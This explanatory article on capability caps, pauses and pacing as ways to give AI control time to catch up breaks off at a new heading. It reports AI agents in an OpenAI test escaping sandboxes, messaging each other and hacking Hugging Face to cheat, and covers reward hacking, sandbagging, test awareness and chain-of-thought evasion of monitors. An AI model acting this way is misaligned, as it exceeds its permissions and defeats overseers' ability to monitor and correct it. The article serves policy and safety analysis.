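# Capability caps and pauses that give AI control time to catch up

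## What a capability cap is meant to do for AI control

A capability cap is a limit on how capable an artificial intelligence (AI) model may be. The limit can apply to the model's performance or to a stand-in such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses for training. The caps that companies, researchers and campaigners proposed in 2025 and 2026 mostly concern frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Proponents worry that AI systems may be improving faster than developers' measures for keeping them from doing serious harm. A cap would give those measures time to catch up.

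### How developers make a frontier model

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, a developer runs a very large amount of text through a neural network and adjusts its weights, the network's internal numbers, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet much use for doing work. Post-training, which covers all later training, makes it useful. In reinforcement learning, a central part of post-training, the model attempts a task such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, recalls that the company's researchers saw in mid-2023 that they could scale up this kind of training to produce "reasoning" models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Such models now also work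 as agents that operate computers and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

Pretraining and post-training can each add capability. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart, in the pretraining figures that OpenAI had published. Nearly all of the company's progress between the two models came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again only with GPT-5.3.

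Developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. In *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, Kumari (2026) reports that Pachocki describes large models as grown more than designed, in that researchers can identify individual mechanisms inside a model but not explain the whole. Developers therefore learn what a new model can do and tends to do largely by testing it after training. Reinforcement learning adds the hazard of reward hacking, in which training strengthens cheating because cheating earns a high score.

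### AI control and why it wears out

AI control means measures meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm even if its aims are bad. It differs from alignment, the attempt to give the system good aims, because control has to work when alignment has failed. Developers run agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers with little or no internet access. They restrict the passwords and systems an agent can reach and guard the model's weights against theft. They also run monitors, often other AI models, that read an agent's actions and chain of thought and block or report anything suspicious. Any of these measures can fail, so developers layer them, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

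Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined the monitoring of more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time on its internal platform. The monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, and a second system, which reads records after the fact, flagged one or two cases per thousand. These figures leave out how much the monitors missed, which is harder to measure and matters most for control.

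Control measures that contain one model may not contain a more capable one. A sandbox works only if the agent cannot find its flaws, and a model that is better at hacking finds more of them. A monitor that reads the chain of thought works only if the model writes its important reasoning there. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, conceded in December 2026 that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. He added that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling the content of its chain of thought when told to.

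Testing also gets harder as models become more capable. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A good result in a safety test may therefore not carry over to ordinary work. Control may also be needed more just as it becomes less effective. According to The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*, Pachocki expects smarter models to meet situations further from their training, where the values they learned may fail to generalise.

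Kaplan thinks that developers can still catch specific misbehaviour, such as escapes from a sandbox or tampering with a test, if they strengthen their separate monitoring models in proportion to the capability of the systems being monitored. Strengthening control measures so that they hold against more capable systems is called hardening. It takes engineers, computing power and time, and a capability cap can supply only the time.

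### Caps, pauses and pacing

A cap on level sets the maximum capability that AI systems may reach. Developers may work at any speed below it, and it stays in place until someone raises or removes it. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, for instance, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Five Nobel laureates were among the first 50,000 or so signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

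A pause is a temporary stop, either to training or to all work that raises capability. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capability without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. According to Kumari, Pachocki's version of pacing is that development should go as fast as confidence in its safety allows.

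Real proposals mix these. The best-known call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), combined a stop of at least six months with a level, since it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. A cap that rises each time developers show adequate safeguards for the next step amounts to pacing.

### A simple model of the gap

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice matters. Suppose capability is 3 units ahead of defences and grows by 1 unit a month, while defences grow by 0.5. With no limit, the gap widens by 0.5 units a month. If capability is held still while defences keep growing, the gap shrinks by 0.5 units a month and closes after six months. If capability then resumes its old growth rate, the gap is back to 3 units six months later.

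| Course taken | Gap at the start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Six-month hold, then the old rates | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Six-month hold, then capability grows by 0.5 a month | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Six-month hold, then defences grow by 1 a month | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| No hold, capability grows by 0.25 a month throughout | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

A pause can close a gap, but the gap will reopen unless capability then grows more slowly or defences grow faster. Pacing can close the gap without a pause if capability grows more slowly than defences. If both grow at the same rate from the start, the gap stays at 3.

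The six-month hold helps even if the old rates resume afterwards. After a year the gap is 3 units instead of 9. Part of that difference exists only because the models are weaker than they would have been, so a fairer comparison takes the same model in both cases. If defences start at 0 and capability at 3, then without a hold capability reaches 9 after six months, when defences are at 3. With the hold, it reaches 9 after twelve months, when defences are at 6. Defences are also 3 units stronger for every later model than they would have been without the hold, though they still fall behind.

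The model omits several complications. Capability and defences have no common unit, so nobody can measure the gap between them directly. How fast defences grow during a hold depends on how many people work on them and whether they have suitable models to study. Capability may not return to its old rate of growth after the hold. Chips keep improving while training is stopped, and companies could use the better hardware all at once when it resumes. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* gives this possible jump, a form of overhang, as one reason a short pause could leave the world worse off than gradual progress would.

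### From the 2023 letter to *Pacing the Frontier*

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published its letter on 22 March 2023, and more than 31,000 people have signed it. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the six-month pause, AI companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Other work on AI could continue.

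No such pause followed, and even people who feared AI had trouble defending the plan. When Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism organised a debate on pausing later that year, he could find nobody to argue for the letter's request, according to Astral Codex Ten. Many participants had signed the letter as a compromise. Most thought that companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might not delay anything. They also expected the most safety-minded companies to be the most likely to comply, which would give the others an advantage. Some preferred to pause just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have more advanced systems to experiment on.

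Amodei similarly objected that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, and he compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models provide plenty of evidence about what goes wrong and how to prevent it. In his judgement, developers could now greatly reduce the risk if they spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. In the simple model, his claim means that defences would have grown very little during a hold in 2023 but would grow much more during one today.

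By July 2026 the demand had also changed. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), roughly 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They argued that companies believed they were close to automating that research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They wanted the tools ready in case they were needed, but did not ask for a pause or an immediate slowdown.

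That narrower request helped to gather signatures from people who disagreed about much else. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and the signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki. An early count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of the staff of Google and its AI lab DeepMind had signed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a planned approach would still be better than a panicked response to a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence that they want to use it now.

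### Amodei's two reasons for slowing down

Amodei went further in September 2026 and called for capabilities to grow more slowly, at a pace that would "still seem fast". He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

One is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which in turn build better ones. Amodei dates a drastic acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026. Infobae reported Anthropic's estimate that since August Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development and has had some part in more than 90%. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI says its agents produce three days' work for every day that its human researchers work.

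Both figures measure who does the work, which is not quite the same as how fast the models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the rate of improvement more directly, using about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data. It found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI, as reported in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

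In the invented example, doubling the growth of capability from 1 unit a month to 2 triples the rate at which the gap between capability and defences widens, from 0.5 to 1.5, if defences keep improving at their old pace. Defences could also improve faster, because the same agents can work on monitoring and alignment. Pachocki wants developers to direct more of their automated research to that work.

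The other reason is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing the hacking skills of several models, mainly an internal research model, in sandboxes meant to cut them off from the internet. Agents found flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure, used them to get online and exchange messages, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mainly trying to cheat by finding solutions to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's investigators counted roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face directly over six days and about 1,200 that exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

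Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar aims might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident alone cannot establish that forecast.

The incident is mixed evidence for a capability limit. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards of its public products to these tests. Its investigators later found that the instructions and software surrounding the public ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. They also concluded that the company's current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A company can fix those omissions without limiting capability. The sandbox failure supports Amodei's case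 better, because OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox and the agents still escaped by chaining together previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI development might need pacing to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed Amodei's essay, but people who favour slowing down still disagree about whether to pause or pace development. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie doubts that either can work. He told Das (2026), in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*, that people who think they can control the speed of development are deluding themselves.

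## Choosing the measure that defines the limit

Whether developers pause development or pace it, they need a way to tell when they have reached the limit. Nobody can measure capability directly, so the limit has to rest on a proxy. A good proxy tracks the abilities that make AI control harder, such as hacking, hiding plans from a monitor and working for days without supervision. It gives similar results for equally capable models from different developers. It is available before anyone uses the model, even inside the company, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. It should also be hard to game, since a limit gives companies a reason to make their models look weak, which is easier than making them look strong on a leaderboard.

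Recent proposals draw on four candidates: training compute, log-perplexity, capability indices and direct tests of dangerous abilities.

### Training compute

Training compute gives earlier warning than any other candidate measure because developers can estimate it before a run begins. It is also counted in arithmetic operations, a unit that is the same in every company.

The link between training compute and capability has weakened, however. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. McCandlish now says that a threshold at that level can miss strong models,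 and that relying on it left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

Compute is an imperfect measure of capability, partly because some uses of it add more capability than others, as Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* points out. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every piece of text it predicts, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words before a grader returns a single score. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model a thousand to a million times less information to learn from per hour of training. Two training runs of 10²⁶ operations can therefore produce very different models. As algorithms become more efficient, the relationship between compute and capability weakens further.

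Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. McCandlish expects this to cover more Claude models than rival models, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. A low threshold makes sense for deciding which models need testing, because including a harmless model is only a small burden. It would be much cruder as a cap, because it would stop weak models as well as strong ones.

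### Log-perplexity and the case for it

Log-perplexity measures what a developer got out of pretraining, regardless of how much compute it used. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus considers it a much better guide than compute alone, according to thezvi, because much of the recent speed-up in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

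log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to token i given the earlier ones. If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its log-perplexity is about 0.77 with natural logarithms. Perplexity is e raised to that power, about 2.15, so on average the model is about as unsure as someone choosing between slightly more than two equally likely options. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Testers use text kept out of the training data, because a model could otherwise score well from memory. OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

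In November 2026, OpenAI published its results going back to GPT-3.5, along with Pachocki's argument for using those results to set limits. The conversion to the probabilities below assumes natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token (geometric mean) | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
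| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Major mathematical results |
| Next range | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | New abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's underlying intelligence and that later methods, including reinforcement learning, mostly draw it out. As models have improved at prediction, they have repeatedly gained new abilities that no one designed. Benchmarks keep becoming obsolete, but from early on OpenAI has tracked progress roughly by how well its models predict.

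He is particularly worried about research on pretraining. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and the results came in a rush once it moved to a model at about 0.76. He thinks discoveries about pretraining could conceivably come in a similar rush as soon as 2027, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up. He wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and to pass the first limit only after a specified advance in monitoring.

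Log-perplexity has a timing advantage because developers can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning turns the model into an agent. Patel notes that loss changes predictably as compute grows, so developers can also forecast a model's log-perplexity and could plan a run to stop short of an agreed limit.

The link with dangerous abilities is weaker. Thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematical results but questions how much of the jump came from better prediction, since nearly everything about the models was improving at once. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which values. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a precaution against abilities that nobody has yet identified. That may still be sensible, because people can only test for particular abilities they have thought of.

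### Four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes

Log-perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. The results also depend on the test text. For example, Pachocki says that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given their training data.

Comparing developers is also difficult because they use different training data, different test texts and often different tokenizers, which cut text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte program into 300 tokens and another cuts it into 250. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.9 on the 300 tokens has a total loss of 270. A model with a log-perplexity of 1.0 on the 250 tokens has a total loss of 250, so it predicted the program better despite its higher log-perplexity. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested that companies may need to report bits-per-byte instead, which is the total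 loss divided by the length of the text in bytes. They would also need shared test texts.

Microsoft has shown that a comparison is possible by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer. Its result was 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called that access a special case. Comparisons within OpenAI's own series may also have problems. Thezvi mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for the tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and reports that the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact. Thezvi doubts Ord's explanation but notes that OpenAI has only a small amount of held-out data.

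Equal improvements in log-perplexity need not mean equal improvements in capability. Some text is impossible to predict, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.60, a drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same drop would remove only about a sixth. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in log-perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so later limits would have to be closer together.

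Log-perplexity leaves out advances made after pretraining, which is the most serious problem with using it to set a cap. Pachocki gives the example of chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity.

### How reinforcement learning gets around a loss limit

Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming OpenAI's disclosure and publishing Anthropic's own curve of pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity. He values loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. His data show how large the gap after pretraining can be. IT之家 reports the losses of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, where higher means more capable. The last column applies a hypothetical limit that bars any model from having a loss below 0.89.

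| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score | Under a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Forbidden |

The loss limit would stop GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which scores 12 points higher. Moving the limit would not help, because any limit strict enough to stop o3 would also stop GPT-4.5, and no loss limit could separate o1 from GPT-4o, although their scores are more than 15 points apart. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A model with very low loss is probably strong, but one with higher loss may be strong too, and a cap needs to rule out that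 possibility.

Loss doesn't capture the skills a model gains from reinforcement learning, because developers measure it on the base model, before that stage. Large-scale reinforcement learning then teaches the model to work through problems in long chains of thought, check its work and use tools. Measuring the loss again afterwards would not help much, because loss measures how well the model predicts the next token of an existing text, while the new skill is finding a solution.

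A defender of loss limits could answer that GPT-4.5 lacked the reasoning training that produced o3, and might well have become the stronger model with it. On this view, a loss limit caps a model's potential, so it is reasonable to stop the better base model first. But the limit would still have let o3 through, and a company's control measures have to cope with the models it actually runs. A loss limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would also have allowed much of OpenAI's progress over the next two years, which came mostly from post-training.

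Limiting only pretraining could even make control harder. If every leading developer agreed to stop pretraining at 0.76, a company that wanted a better model would put its chips and researchers into reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this could favour smaller base models with heavier post-training. That would leave more room for reward hacking. The switch would be expensive because reinforcement learning is inefficient, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows how much reinforcement learning can achieve.

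Anthropic has some evidence that better base models behave better. IT之家 lists average scores for misaligned behaviour in automated tests, where lower is better. Roughly from smallest to largest, the models scored 3.19 (Haiku 5.5), 3.10 (Sonnet 5.5), 2.79 (Opus 5.5) and 2.67 (Fable 5.2). If size is the reason, a pretraining limit would hold back the better-behaved models. The evidence is weak, though, because larger models also notice more often that they are being tested, as Kaplan acknowledges, and the four models may differ in ways other than size.

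Developers could game a loss limit by choosing a test text that their model predicts badly, or by saving useful training data for a later stage that the limit does not count. Pachocki himself notes that progress in algorithms can blur the line between training phases. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another objection, from Anthropic, that a company could obey the limit and use the time to find better training methods.

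### Capability indices

A score taken after all training would include what reinforcement learning adds. A single benchmark is a poor choice for this score because models eventually get close to the maximum. A typical example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. According to Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores much above 93% are hardly possible without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU results.

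A capability index joins many benchmarks into one scale, so that hard new tests can take over from easy old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a statistical method that places both models and benchmarks on a single scale, even when different models have taken different tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* trace the calculation to item response theory, a method for estimating a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. In a common form of the theory,

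expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The method looks for the values that best fit all the known results. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 139 and a slope of 0.1. The formula predicts a score of 23% for GPT-4o at 127, 45% for GPT-4.5 at 137 and 73% for o3 at 149.

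The same formula shows why saturation also limits an index. A model 30 points above this benchmark's difficulty level should score about 95%, and a model 50 points above it about 99%. That 20-point difference, almost the distance from GPT-4o to o3, would change the score by only four percentage points, which a few faulty questions could hide. A cap that uses an index therefore needs a steady supply of tests that the strongest models still fail.

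A point on a capability index doesn't represent a fixed amount of capability either. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the Epoch index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The essay adds that the index measures how well models tend to score on benchmarks, which reflects general capability only imperfectly. An index can still rank models well enough to be useful for a limit, but it can't show that a model at 160 is safe to contain and a model at 165 is not.

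A limit that binds several companies also needs an index they all share. Anthropic adapted Epoch's method for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few results link the internal and public data, so Anthropic's scores do not match Epoch's public ones, according to the notes *Epoch AI*. If each company chose its own benchmarks, a score of 150 could mean quite different things at different companies. A company could also keep its official score down by giving the model little time to reason during testing.

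METR measures capability in more concrete units. Its time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this measure reveals almost nothing about AI's wider effects, partly because the tasks are unrealistic. METR acknowledges that all the tasks can be scored automatically, that none involves other agents and that few penalize mistakes. Witkin's conclusion goes too far when the aim is to set a limit, because any measure that ranks models reliably can serve that purpose. But the lack of other agents in the tasks matters for control, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

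### Direct tests of dangerous abilities

Two models with the same index score may differ greatly in their ability to break out of a sandbox. Direct tests measure such abilities one by one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test for biological weapons in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. In a test for AI control, the model itself would be the attacker. Testers could tell it to carry out a forbidden task and record how often it succeeds without setting off a monitor's alarm.

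Several companies already use dangerous abilities as thresholds in their safety frameworks. They name in advance an ability that would create intolerable risk without adequate safeguards, then test for it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, thinks capability tests are not on track to fill the role these commitments give them. One obstacle is cost. Patel notes that direct tests of frontier models may need human experts or outside software environments, which limits how many tests developers can run. Testers also need a finished model, and by then the company has already spent the money to build it and has a strong reason to use it.

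A test result also applies only to the setup in which the model was tested. A model with web access and a place to run code can do things that it cannot do in a plain chat window, and more time to reason can have a similar effect. Testers should therefore give a model the best tools and the longest reasoning time that it might have in use, and repeat the tests when either improves. Compute and log-perplexity would not reflect any of these later gains.

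Test results are harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. A model that wanted to stay below a limit could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests of behaviour have a related problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what many people would expect. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests could help rank models even though they misjudged how often each one would misbehave. This gives some support for using such tests to compare models, but less for using them with a limit that depends on an exact failure rate. The study did not test whether models hide dangerous abilities. OpenAI also warns that a newer model may easily recognise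 a test that looked realistic to an older one.

### A combined measure

None of the four candidates is good enough alone, and the two companies' positions are closer than some headlines suggested. Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Kaplan supports sharing loss data, but wants a limit to use a capability index taken after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies to check the results.

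These measures would be used at different stages. Before a large run, the developer would report the planned compute and the expected loss. After pretraining, it would report the actual loss, measured in bits-per-byte on a shared test text. After reinforcement learning, but before internal use, testers would measure the index score and try to get the model past the company's own monitors and sandboxes. Once agents were working in the company, auditors would track how much faster research was moving.

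The developers would also have to decide how to combine the readings. Averaging them would be a mistake, because a reassuring index score could offset an alarming result in a monitor test. Acting when any one reading crosses its limit is safer, though it causes more false alarms. With a loss limit of 0.89 and an index limit of 145, GPT-4.5 would cross the first and o3 the second, while GPT-4o and o1 would pass. Developers could reduce false alarms by letting a low loss trigger extra testing and reserving a stop for the index and the direct tests. Under that rule, GPT-4.5 could go ahead if it passed the extra tests, but o3 could not go ahead because it crosses the index limit.

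The monitor tests should probably count most for AI control, because they compare a model with the defences that have to contain it. A company with better monitors could safely run a stronger model, whereas a fixed index score would set the same limit for every company. Pretraining loss and the index would mainly give early warning and guard against a model that deliberately fails the direct tests. A model seems unlikely to be able to fake weakness in its pretraining loss, because testers calculate it from the model's predictions before the later training that turns it into an agent.

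The speed of research is the hardest part to quantify. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If companies agreed to stop at a doubling, that estimate could not show whether Anthropic had reached it. The answer also depends on which models the auditors may test. Adding recent internal models raised another estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

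## Choosing the brake: compute limits, waiting periods and safeguard tests

A capability measure has no effect until someone attaches a rule that forbids something. The rule could forbid any of several steps in AI development, which runs in a loop. Researchers and AI agents run experiments to find better algorithms and training data. The company uses the best of what they find in a large training run, tests the new model and then uses it internally, where it helps with the next round of experiments.

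A rule can restrict large training runs, experiments, or the use of a new model in AI research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that withholding only the public release does not slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because the company can still use the model internally.

### A ceiling on a single training run

The simplest rule forbids any training run that uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Companies may still do smaller runs, continue research and sell the models they already have. Auditors can estimate the total from the number of chips and the time they ran. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists the ability of outsiders to check compliance as one of the attractions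 of compute.

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. Exceeding this threshold brings extra duties, but the developer can still go ahead with the training run. Some proposals for an international agreement would prohibit training runs above such a threshold.

A company under a compute limit would try to do some of the work outside the training run that auditors count. Epoch AI notes that developers also use compute for distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, and for training reward models, which grade other models' answers. A rule that left these out would be easy to avoid. Even if the rule counted them, the company could use its remaining chips for experiments, and what it learned would make the next permitted run stronger.

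### A research compute cap

A research compute cap limits the experiments as well. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, favours this brake. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe a version where a company may use only a small share of its computing power, such as 15%, to make AI more capable. That share must cover experiments, data preparation, training runs and any AI agents that help with these. The company may use the rest to serve customers, run monitors or do safety research.

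Each company would log every job on its chips, recording the hours it took, who ran it, and which model and data it involved. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs, counting any that improved both safety and capability as capability work. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. In Larsen and Dean's invented example, capability work starts at 66% of compute and customers get 19%. When capability work falls to 20%, the customers' share rises to 51%, so the company has more to sell while its research slows.

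A company could get around the cap by hiding chips from the auditor or passing off capability work as safety work. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company under a 15% cap could actually use 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows.

An earlier plan, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, set minimums instead. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability work. It would also have to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. If it used that share for capability research, it would be using its own compute to help all its competitors, so auditors would not need to decide which research counted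 as safety. However, companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.

Raising the customers' minimum to 100% would amount to a pause. A company could get around the minimum by having an outside customer generate training data with its model and then buying the data back, so the plan would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data.

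### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

A waiting period lets a company make a new model but restricts how the company may use it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes a waiting period among five principles for US legislation. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the period much longer.

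Amodei wants to stop recursive self-improvement before it runs without people. He sees no reason to forbid companies from using models to write code that filters training data, which they have done for years. He says AI cannot yet build its own successors without human involvement but may soon be able to.

During the wait, the company may test the new model, sell it and continue its research with older models. It may also be able to use the new model for safety work, which Anthropic exempts in its own 14-day trial of the idea, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*. The wait slows the step from one model to the next. It also directly helps AI control, because the newest model, which testers know least about, temporarily has no chance to sabotage capability research or pass its own aims on to its successor.

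The AI Futures Project has proposed a longer waiting period, under which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. It has also considered a freeze, which would bar any model above a fixed capability level from AI research for as long as the rule lasts.

Auditors would have to look at what AI agents do and decide whether it counts as AI research. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors would also have to account for all the company's chips, because it could run the forbidden model on hidden ones. The company could also have outside users of the public model do the research and bring back the results. Amodei's wording would also allow a company to make many small upgrades, none of them significant alone, and put each to work immediately.

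The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the waiting period but would also require a company to make a model publicly available for at least 90 days before using it to build the next one. Many more people could then find its faults. A company that thought a model too dangerous to release could never use it to build a successor, which makes this a stronger brake than Amodei's. The requirement could also tempt companies to release a model before its safeguards were ready.

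### A delayed pretraining run

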